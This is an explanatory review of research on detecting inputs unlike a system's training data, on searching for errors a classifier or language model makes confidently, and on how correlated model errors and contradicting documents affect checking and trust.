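A classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other. The probabilities of the two categories must add up to one, so it can express doubt only by putting both near 50%. Nothing in its training makes it do that for aeroplanes. If it treats pointed shapes as evidence for "cat", it may label the aeroplane a cat with high confidence because of the wings and tail.

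Recognising inputs unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution detection. A detector gives each input a familiarity score and flags those that score below a threshold. One measure of its performance is AUROC, the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random novel one. Another is the miss rate, the share of novel inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass. A detector that scores inputs at random has a miss rate of 95%.

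*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an input can be novel. It can belong to a new category, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier with no aeroplane label, in which case every available answer is wrong. Or the conditions can have changed, as with scans from another hospital or typed digits instead of handwritten ones. The system can then still choose the right label, and a user would usually prefer a correct answer to an alarm. Engineers even design image networks so that such changes don't affect their predictions, which makes the predictions a poor way to detect the changes.

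### Four kinds of score

The simplest score is the highest class probability:

$$s(x)=\max_k \hat p_k(x)$$

The softmax takes no extra computation, but it discards useful information about the overall level of the raw scores. Scores of −7, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities (84%, 11% and 4%) as scores of 3, 1 and 0, even though the lower scores may mean that the input matches none of the categories well. Some detectors therefore use the largest raw score instead.

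A second family measures distance from the training examples. It uses the network's features, the list of numbers $e(x)$ in its last layer before the category scores. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category:

$$s(x)=-\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average of the features for category $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how widely the features vary within categories. Dividing by this variation gives more weight to deviations in features that vary less. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 units adds 25 to the squared distance for the first feature but only 0.25 for the second.

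Outlier exposure changes the training instead. The developer adds a collection of sample outliers and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the categories for each of them:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{\text{familiar}}\,\ell(f(x),y)+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{outliers}}\,\ell(f(x'),\text{uniform})$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. Finally, a developer can train a generative model instead of a classifier, use it to estimate how likely each input is, $p(x)$, and treat unlikely inputs as novel.

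The first score works only if unknown inputs look uncertain to the system. *Learning and the Unknown* (Boult et al., 2019) objects that "uncertain is not unknown", meaning that unknown inputs may not look uncertain. It also argues that a background category for everything irrelevant is not enough.

### Dogs among the cats

Li and colleagues go further and argue that all four approaches measure the wrong thing. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell apart photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with about 95% accuracy. They then tried to detect photographs of dogs using the Mahalanobis distance, but the AUROC was 0.537, hardly better than chance. The training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats.

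Three categories are very few, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that used only the network's features and learned from labelled examples of both familiar and novel images. Even the oracle could not fully separate the two on the harder collections. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method based on those features. That is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate more of the images, but a real detector has no labelled novel images to learn from.

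The detectors also fell well short of the oracle. Much of the gap came from features that didn't help distinguish familiar images from novel ones. When the researchers used the novel images to choose the most informative combinations of features, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one kind of novelty worsened detection of other kinds, so a developer who doesn't know which kind will appear can't choose them in advance.

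Class probabilities did not reliably distinguish familiar images from novel ones. The networks gave low-confidence predictions for familiar photographs showing several objects, because these have more than one reasonable label, and this uncertainty separated them from novel photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks also labelled many novel images with high confidence. Across 14 networks, scores based on the network's outputs had an average miss rate above 60%.

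Li and colleagues found similar failures in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another failed to recognise more than 95% of the examples from a second data set, SNLI, as unlike its training data. However, SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so this is a case of changed conditions, in which it may be right for the model to answer confidently.

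Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap between the oracle and real detectors on 19 combinations of models and data. With posts about Apple hardware as the novel category, a linear classifier with labels reached an AUROC of 0.88, while detectors without labels got between 0.51 and 0.60. Such tests can easily go wrong. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, on supposedly novel office memos because its training data already included memos. After Balachandran removed them, the figure rose to 0.911.

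### Why the usual remedies fall short

Larger networks trained on more data learn more features, and Li and colleagues agree that this helps, but progress on the hardest collection was slow. With the largest model they tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error was still above 5%, and the best real detector's error was considerably higher.

One argument against using ensembles and Bayesian methods to detect novel inputs is that disagreement among models reflects doubt about the right parameters. That doubt shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though novel inputs remain as novel as before. In a test with a single Bayesian layer, more training data made detection worse. The argument is weaker for whole networks. Enough data can determine every parameter of one linear layer, but large networks that agree on all familiar inputs may still disagree about novel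 ones, unless they share the same mistake.

Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the new-category tests, but not on handwritten digits, which differ greatly from the natural photographs in the other tests. It also reduced accuracy under changed conditions by more than 10%. An explicit "other" category also worked for only some unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

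A generative model estimates how probable an input is among familiar data, but a more accurate model can be worse at detecting novel inputs. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and novel inputs are numbers from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar numbers gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred on −10, gives 0.92, the best possible, because it treats large numbers as unlikely and the novel numbers tend to be larger. If the novel numbers were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08. The best detection score depends on the ratio of an input's probability among novel inputs to its probability among familiar ones, and familiar data provide information only about the second probability.

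### When familiar examples are enough

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proved that in several settings no method can learn to detect novel inputs from familiar examples alone, and described conditions under which one can. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that this can be impossible even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries between the two.

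If familiar and novel inputs are known to be at least a distance $\tau$ apart, a detector can avoid accepting any novel input by accepting only inputs closer than $\tau$ to some training example. Its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate, but the number of examples needed has no fixed limit unless the familiar inputs lie within a region of limited size. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work as well as they do because real data have favourable properties such as this separation. The features of the three-category network had no gap between dogs and cats, so the rule could not have worked there.

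### A guarantee from unlabelled data

A developer can also learn about novel inputs from the place where the system will work. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, took up the problem of the insect classifier that had to handle species outside its list. They assume two collections: a clean one with only known species, and an unlabelled one from real streams, of which a share $\alpha$ is novel. Nobody has to mark which specimens those are. The method has four steps:

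1. The developer trains an anomaly detector on the clean collection. It gives stranger inputs higher scores.
2. The detector scores both collections.
3. For each possible threshold $u$, a program counts the share of scores at or below $u$ in the clean collection, $F_0(u)$, and in the mixed one, $F_m(u)$. It then works out the same share for the novel inputs alone:

$$F_a(u)=\frac{F_m(u)-(1-\alpha)F_0(u)}{\alpha}$$

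4. The program picks the highest threshold at which $F_a(u)$ is no greater than the share of novel inputs that the developer is willing to miss.

Suppose 10% of the stream specimens are novel, and 95% of the clean scores and 86% of the mixed scores lie at or below the alarm threshold. The fraction of novel scores at or below the threshold is then $F_a=(0.86-0.9\times0.95)/0.1=0.05$, so the alarm catches 95% of the novel specimens and wrongly flags 5% of the known ones.

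With finite data the shares are only estimates. Liu and colleagues proved that the method misses at most $\epsilon$ more than planned, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, if each collection contains more than

$$n=\frac12\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac1\epsilon\right)^2\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

examples. For $\delta=\epsilon=0.05$ and 10% novel inputs, this comes to about 315,000 examples in each collection. If only 1% are novel, it comes to about 35 million.

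In practice, far fewer examples can be enough. In a simulation with a target of 98% and 10% novel inputs, the method detected 97.5% of the novel inputs when each collection had 10,000 examples. Its false alarm rate was 8.8%, compared with 3.7% for a perfectly chosen threshold. With 100 examples per collection and 1% novel inputs, it detected only 71%.

The guarantee holds however poor the anomaly detector is, but a poor detector raises more false alarms. With the three-category network's AUROC of 0.537, catching 95% of the dogs would mean flagging at least 43% of the familiar photographs. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) extends the idea with a method that picks out likely outliers from the unlabelled data and then trains a new detector on them, with proven limits on the error of both steps. The new detector can learn which differences matter in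 that deployment.

Both methods supply the information about novel inputs that Li and colleagues say is missing. The threshold method also needs the share $\alpha$, or at least an upper limit on it. Too high a limit is safe but causes more false alarms. In one set of tests, overstating the share by at most one percentage point raised the false alarm rate by up to 34 points. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, compared nine ways of estimating the share and found several usable. But Dietterich (2021), in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, notes that the data do not determine the share in general, and that reasonable assumptions yield only a lower limit, whereas the guarantee requires an upper one. The novel inputs must also keep coming from the same source. This may hold for a while in an insect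 survey, but it would not hold against an attacker who chooses inputs to avoid detection.

### Does broad training leave less that is new?

Another reply to the critique is that a network with broad enough training will already have features for dogs. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) tested networks pretrained on a very large image collection, using a standard pair of small-image data sets. The AUROC rose from a previous best of 0.85 to 0.96, and to 0.987 with a single example image of each new category. These categories were missing from the final list of labels, but the pretraining images probably included many of the same things. The result therefore supports broad training, but it is little evidence of how well networks detect objects that are missing from the pretraining data too.

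Later tests were less encouraging. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors built on CLIP, a model that matches images with written labels and learned from a very broad range of pictures. Each of 17 image collections was used in turn as the familiar one. Every detector had a miss rate above 80% on at least one collection, and the best detector often differed from one collection to another.

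Which detector works best depends on the images, and de la Jara and colleagues trace this to two kinds of evidence, how strongly an image matches its best label and how far that label stands out from the rest. The softmax keeps only the second. With bird species as the familiar categories, a softmax score missed 23% of novel images and the largest raw score missed 2%, while on ImageNet the softmax score did better. De la Jara and colleagues therefore accept an image only if it looks familiar on both measures and on the original detector's score. This lowered the softmax detector's average miss rate from 42.6% to 30.5%. A developer who picks a detector from a public ranking should evidently test it again on the images it will handle.

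### What is novel to a language model?

Almost every long prompt is a string of words that has never occurred before, so new wording is useless as a warning that an input is unlike the training data. It is also hard to find a subject that is new to a model trained on much of the internet. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that broad training makes many subjects less unfamiliar, but that for language models a shift from the training data can also involve new goals and new forms of interaction. An agent may therefore face an unfamiliar task even when it understands every word of the request.

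Researchers often define familiar inputs by a narrower dataset than everything the model was trained on. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), for example, treats a set of school science questions as familiar and medical or legal exam questions as novel, even though a language model's original training text also covers medicine and law. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) reported almost perfect detection of novel inputs on an easy version of this task, using distances between a pretrained model's features, with a miss rate of 0% in most cases.

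*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect unfamiliar inputs to models trained for one job, such as summarising BBC news. It cites an earlier finding that such a model, given articles from CNN, may reply "All images are copyrighted". Earlier detectors averaged the features of all the tokens in a text, which can hide what is unusual. For example, if familiar texts combine tokens with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and unfamiliar ones combine (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both average to zero. The new method learns which tokens to give more weight. It cut the average miss rate from 28% to 5% for summaries, but only from 77% to 70% for translation from English to French.

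Hofmann and colleagues also tried perplexity, a measure of how little probability a model assigns to a text, on the model's own summaries. Its average AUROC was 0.64, and on CNN articles it was 0.42, worse than chance. Failing to process an article can lead a model to write a fluent stock phrase, to which it assigns high probability.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, looked for novelty in a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites this activity $\mathbf x$ as a combination $D\mathbf z$ of a few features from a large dictionary. Strange inputs should need more features, or rarer ones, and leave a larger error:

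$$F(\mathbf x)=\frac{\lVert\mathbf x-D\mathbf z\rVert^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

In this score, $s$ is the typical error on training text, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is how often that feature is active in training. A feature active 1% of the time adds 4.6 to the score per unit of strength, while one active half the time adds nothing.

One experiment used a small model trained only on children's stories without typing errors, so that such errors would be new to it. When every word contained an error, nearly 30% more features were active in the model. The experiment then gave larger models a standard exam with errors in 5% of the words. Accuracy fell from 67% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91% to 86% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, even though the latter's written reasoning usually suggested that it had noticed the errors. The number of active features also rose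 in Llama. But typing errors are common on the internet and don't change the right answer, so the exam tested how these larger models respond to changed conditions. The results show that internal activity can reveal a disturbed input, but they don't show that it can reveal an unfamiliar subject or task.

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) applies novelty scores to each next-token prediction. It reports strong results at detecting reasoning errors, using only a single answer and no extra training. The scores are used to flag wrong answers instead of unusual questions, which is closer to what a user wants to know.

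The world can also change while the questions stay the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. The outdated rules that some chatbots gave in Full Fact's test are another example. A detector that examines only the question has nothing unusual to detect in such cases.

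## How are errors found when the system is sure of them?

When a system confidently gives a wrong answer to an ordinary question, neither its confidence score nor a novelty detector flags the error. Someone has to compare the answer with the truth, which takes time or money, so the problem is choosing which answers to check. Machine learning practitioners usually check the answers with the lowest confidence. This finds many errors, but the system had already marked those answers as doubtful, and checking them leaves fewer checks for the confident ones. The system's own scores do little to separate wrong confident answers from right ones, so that information has to come from outside the system, for example from a person, a document or another program.

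Random checks are slow when errors are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a firm that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech, which make up fewer than one page in 1,000. Even if the rate were one in 1,000 and the firm's classifier got 95% of each kind of page right, it would pass hate speech as harmless on only one page in 20,000. An inspector would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one of these errors, and would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

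### Paying people for confident errors

Attenberg and colleagues paid workers on an online marketplace to find pages that the classifier got wrong. They needed several attempts to get the incentives right. At first, workers had to wait up to a few hours for human judges to confirm an error. When the researchers let workers see the classifier's result immediately, many submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, because these were easier to find. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version had separate tasks for the two kinds of error and paid more for errors made with higher confidence, up to 50 cents at close to 100%.

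For comparison, students who inspected pages drawn evenly from all levels of confidence found errors in 16% of cases for an adult-content classifier and 9% for a hate-speech classifier. Among the pages that paid workers submitted, the error rates were 25% and 27%. This comparison favors the workers, who could see the verdict and drop a page before submitting it. The severity of the errors is better evidence. The classifier was 100% confident in a quarter of the mistakes that workers found, while most of those in the students' sample were borderline.

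The errors the workers found also followed patterns. A new classifier trained on some of them classified the rest well, which it could not have done if the errors were unrelated. It did poorly on the errors from the students' sample, so the two methods had exposed different weaknesses.

### Searching where errors have turned up

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the choice of what to check, so that people only had to supply the true labels. Suppose a classifier learns from photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two categories, so the classifier may confidently label every white dog a cat. Such errors cluster, and finding one is a reason to check similar photographs. The method has three steps:

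1. A program collects all inputs to which the classifier gave a chosen label, here "cat", with a confidence above 65%.
2. It sorts them into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description.
3. It has a person check one input from each group, and then uses a bandit algorithm to choose which group to sample next.

Bandit algorithms take their name from slot machines. A gambler has to divide a limited number of coins between machines that have paid well and machines that he has hardly tried. In simplified form, the algorithm picks the group with the highest value of

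$$\bar u_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar u_i$ is the share of errors among the inputs checked in group $i$, $n_i$ is the number of checks in that group, and $n$ is the number of checks overall. The second term is a bonus for groups that the search has hardly explored. The table shows an invented search after 20 checks.

| Group | Checked | Errors | Share of errors | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
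| White dogs | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| White cats | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brown dogs | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.72 |

The algorithm picks the brown dogs, although the white dogs have the higher error rate so far. If the classifier also got the next brown dog wrong, that group's total becomes 1.70 and the algorithm stays with it. If the classifier got it right, the total drops to 1.50 and the algorithm returns to the white dogs.

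The full method also subtracts the cost of each check. Checked photographs leave their group, so the group can run out of errors. For this reason, the method gives older results less weight. A result's weight is the number of photographs left in the group now, divided by the number left just after the check that produced the result. If the group has shrunk from 40 to 20 since then, the result counts half.

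Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the bandit method on film reviews, plot summaries, product reviews and photographs of cats and dogs, allowing it to check 20% of the confident predictions. On the photographs, it came closer to the best possible search than checking at random or checking the least confident of these predictions first. It also beat two methods that looked for inputs far from the training data, even though only those methods had access to that data. The search soon moved away from the white cats, which the classifier usually got right.

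The method relies on confident errors clustering and on features that can distinguish the clusters. If the errors are scattered at random, finding one does not help locate the next, and no search can do better than random checks.

### Counting errors or covering blind spots

Scoring a search by the number of errors it finds rewards staying close to the last one. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that this counts a near copy of a known error as much as the discovery of a new blind spot. It also ignores whether the errors found show how far a blind spot extends, and whether users will often meet errors like them. When they tested the bandit method on photographs, most of the first five errors it found were images of similar-looking tabby cats near a cage.

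They proposed scoring a set of errors $S$ by how well it covers all the inputs under search:

$$U=\sum_x c_x\,\max_{q\in S}\,\text{sim}(x,q)$$

Here $c_x$ is the classifier's confidence on input $x$, and $\text{sim}(x,q)$ is the similarity of $x$ to a known error $q$, from 0 to 1. Suppose there are two groups of 100 photographs, all with a confidence of about 1. An error in one group has a similarity of 0.9 to the photographs in that group and 0.1 to those in the other, so it scores 90 + 10 = 100. Adding a near copy of that error, which raises the similarity within its group to 0.92, adds only 2 points. Adding an error from the other group instead, with a similarity of 0.9 to the photographs there, adds 80.

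To search with this score, a program estimates the chance that each unchecked input is an error, multiplies it by the coverage the error would add, and checks the input with the highest result. It then revises its estimates for similar inputs. On four data sets like those of Lakkaraju and colleagues, this search gave 24% to 46% more coverage than the bandit method. On average, it reached 61% of the coverage that a similar search would achieve if given the location of every error.

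The bandit method was not designed for this score, so its loss is unsurprising. The score also depends on how similarity is measured. Bansal and Weld compared photographs by their raw pixels, which may not match the features that mislead the classifier. And an error gets credit for covering nearby inputs, even those the classifier gets right. Still, a hundred misclassified tabbies reveal only one weakness, so coverage seems the better aim for someone deciding whether to use a classifier at all.

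*Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) combines algorithms with human ingenuity. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes the idea. A program learns readable rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions, and the researchers then challenge workers with a rule. Work on language models still uses both older ideas. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searches for many distinct kinds of failure and stops giving credit for a kind after a fixed number of examples. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) uses a bandit algorithm to choose which clusters of failures to include when retraining a model.

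### Wrong, certain and able to answer correctly

A language model can be confidently wrong about something it gets right when the question comes in another form. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters:

1. They asked each factual question six times in a standard format and kept those that the model answered correctly every time.
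2. They asked these questions again after a short introduction. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In another, a weaker student named Bob is taking a test on which guessing is better than leaving a blank.
3. When the answer was now wrong, they measured the model's confidence by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the next most likely token, and by semantic entropy. They counted the model as certain if its confidence exceeded the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

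Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold. Models tuned to follow instructions were worse. In the base version of Mistral, a small open model, about a fifth of the errors had a confidence of at least 0.5, while in the tuned version about a fifth had at least 0.9. Chance does not explain these errors, because the same questions tended to produce them after both introductions. For the tuned Mistral model on one group of questions, the two sets of high-confidence errors overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors.

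Methods that withhold low-confidence answers let many of the wrong answers through, which is almost inevitable when the errors were selected for high confidence. A stricter threshold would stop more of these errors but also withhold more right answers, because the models were often unsure when they were correct.

A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), uses more ordinary prompts and sorts errors by whether the model can produce the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B normally named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Depending on the model, questions and prompt, models wrongly answered 3% to 14% of the questions they "knew", and were certain in 9% to 43% of those cases. These ranges suggest that errors made with certainty affect at most about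 6% of the questions a model can answer.

"Knowing" here means only six correct answers in one format, so the researchers tested whether errors on questions a model knows really differ from errors on questions it doesn't. They shifted the models' internal activity in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions a model could answer, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions it never got right. The gap supports the distinction, although most errors of both kinds remained.

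The follow-up also compared ways of stopping confident errors on questions the model could answer correctly. Instructing the model to reflect worked worst, methods based on its confidence worked better, and linear probes of its internal activity worked best, especially when the training data included many such errors. So part of the information about which answers were wrong was inside the model, but the researchers needed labelled errors to find it. A user without labels could ask the question in several forms, since the answer often changes. Conflicting answers would reveal a problem but not which answer is right.

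### What an outside check has in common with the system

An outside check helps only where it does not make the same errors as the system. Human experts have other sources of knowledge, such as experiments and practical experience. But language models learn from text people wrote, so a popular misconception can mislead both. Experts may also accept a false answer because it sounds direct and confident, as people often did in the experiment on hedged and unhedged answers.

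Retrieval, in which a program looks up documents, can correct a model's error about a fact that it has forgotten or that has changed since its training. It fails if the documents repeat the error, which is likely when the model learned the error from similar documents. The model may also misread what it finds, because it still relies on its own judgement to interpret the documents. *SearchAuditor* (2026) classifies the failures of agents that search over many steps, including trusting a snippet without opening the original source, explaining away a contradiction, and giving an answer that the evidence does not support.

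A computer-checked proof is the check that depends least on the system being checked. A small program verifies every step, so the model's confidence and fluency don't affect the result. But the proof establishes only the formal statement, and if the same model translated the user's request into that statement, a misunderstanding can go unnoticed. For example, if a user wants proof that a program sorts lists, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Most everyday questions, such as whether a drug is safe for a particular patient, also have no formal statement to prove.

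Automated search can run far more checks than people can, but it inherits the errors of whatever supplies the right answers. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) took its answers from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote questions from selected paragraphs, and whenever a model got most of the questions on a paragraph wrong, the search moved to similar paragraphs. The models got 38% of the resulting questions wrong, compared with 30% for an earlier method that searched by topic. In a sample of 1,000 questions, human checkers found that the source paragraph supported every answer. The search can find gaps that GPT-4o shares, because GPT-4o only has to copy the answer from the page. It can't find errors that Wikipedia shares, and it doesn't separate confident errors from hesitant ones.

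*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) applied a similar search to assistants that answer questions about meetings, and found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random probing. The search programs and the strongest assistant were both from the GPT-5.2 family, so they might misread a transcript in the same way. To reduce this risk, the researchers calibrated their evaluator against judges that used another company's model.

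### How often models make the same mistake

The easiest check is to ask a model the same question again, but this misses errors the model makes consistently. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. An exploratory test with three Claude models, which come from a different company, found some of the same errors more often than chance would explain.

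*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a larger scale. Across 71 models answering questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may account for part of this, since two accurate models will give the same right answer to a mislabelled question and both be marked wrong. A model used as a judge overrates weaker models because it marks as correct the mistakes it shares with them.

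More recent results also show that models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

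Adding models to a vote cannot help when all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, though that is only 17 problems. In further tests, every model failed on 7.9% of programming tasks and 12.7% of science questions without answer options.

Correlations between pairs of models do not determine this rate. Suppose three models each get half of the questions wrong, and any two of them err independently. All three may be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 25% of questions, depending on how often the third model is wrong when the other two are. Chen's figures limit what a vote can achieve, but they don't show how often a user would get no warning. On open-ended questions, models that are all wrong may give different answers, and their disagreement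 would give the user a reason to check.

Forecasting errors seem to be even more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. This is weaker evidence of shared bias than it looks, because part of every forecasting error comes from chance in the outcome, so even two perfect forecasters would have identical errors.

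Two models are less likely to make the same errors on questions that both can answer. In the *HACK* experiments, the overlap between two models' errors on such questions was 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean identical errors. If each model erred independently on 10% of questions, the overlap would be about 0.05. A second model should therefore be better at catching these errors than those caused by gaps and misconceptions that both models picked up in training.

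### Choosing a second model

Users often pick a checker from another company in the hope that it will fail differently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may gain little. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

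If a model and its checker each have an error rate of 20%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they will both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Using a checker with a 10% error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.3%. Even if the better checker's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's, the figure would be 8%.

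Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using two kinds of linear probe to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Accuracy is therefore usually a better basis for choosing a checker than model family.

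Testers can detect some shared errors without knowing the truth by giving two models a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. In tests on models' written verdicts, up to 37% of the claims that two models accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, there is no contradiction to detect. A detector trained on labelled examples of shared errors could find some of these too, with an AUROC of up to 0.82 on familiar data but only about 0.65 on data sets it had not seen.

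## How far should a system trust the information it is given?

A document or a user can correct a model's mistake, but can also talk it out of a right answer. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much a contradiction should count. Suppose a model is 80% sure that a bridge opened in 1931, a document denies it, and the source is right with probability $r$. The odds that the bridge did open in 1931 become

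$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{denial})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{denial})}=\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer to a yes-or-no question, then reads a document that contradicts it. If the source is right 90% of the time, the model's confidence should fall to about 31%. If the source is right 60% of the time, confidence should fall only to about 73%. The document should change the model's answer only if the source is right more than 80% of the time.

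The example assumes that the model's 80% confidence is calibrated, that the source is equally reliable about true and false claims, and that the source's mistakes are independent of the model's. The second assumption fails for a press office that denies every accusation, so its denial should not change the model's confidence. The third fails for a web page that repeats the text the model learned the date from, so the page's agreement is not additional evidence.

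Usually $r$ is also uncertain. Suppose the model considers it equally likely that the source is right 90% of the time or 60% of the time. After the denial, its confidence in 1931 should be 57%, and the probability it assigns to the source being the more reliable kind should fall from 50% to 37%. When a source contradicts a well-supported belief, the model should become less confident in both the belief and the source.

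### When a document contradicts memory

*ClashEval* (2024) tested how models of that time handled conflicts between their memory and a document. The researchers gave the models questions with documents, and altered the answer in some of them. The table separates the cases where only the model's memory was right from those where only the document was right.

| Model | Memory right: kept its answer | Memory right: followed the document | Document right: followed it |
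|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 39% | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 84% |

When GPT-4o had the right answer and was given a wrong document, it switched to the document's answer 61% of the time. Whether it relied on documents too much depends on how often they are wrong. A program that always copied the document would be right in every conflict where the document was right. By these figures, Claude Opus would do better than that program only if more than about 14% of the documents that contradicted its answers were wrong, and GPT-4o only if more than about 23% were. With a well-kept collection, copying could easily be the better policy.

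However, the models followed a document less often when its answer was further from the truth, and more often when they had given their own answer a low probability. A system that applied Bayes' rule would show both tendencies.

A false claim is harder to dislodge if a model learns it in training than if it reads it in its prompt. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compared models that read a false claim in their prompt with models trained on many artificial documents consistent with it. The researchers then told the models that they had been trained on false facts and urged them to scrutinise their beliefs. Linear probes of the models' internal activity indicated that this warning weakened the belief from the prompt more than the belief from training. A model can recognise a document in its prompt as somebody's claim, but it may no longer connect what it learned in training to a source it could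 doubt.

### When a user pushes back

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), Kumaran and colleagues studied how models respond to advice. A model answered a two-option question, received advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy, and then chose again. The researchers sometimes hid the model's first answer when it made the second choice. Seeing the first answer made models more confident in it and less likely to change it, even though it gave them no new evidence about the question.

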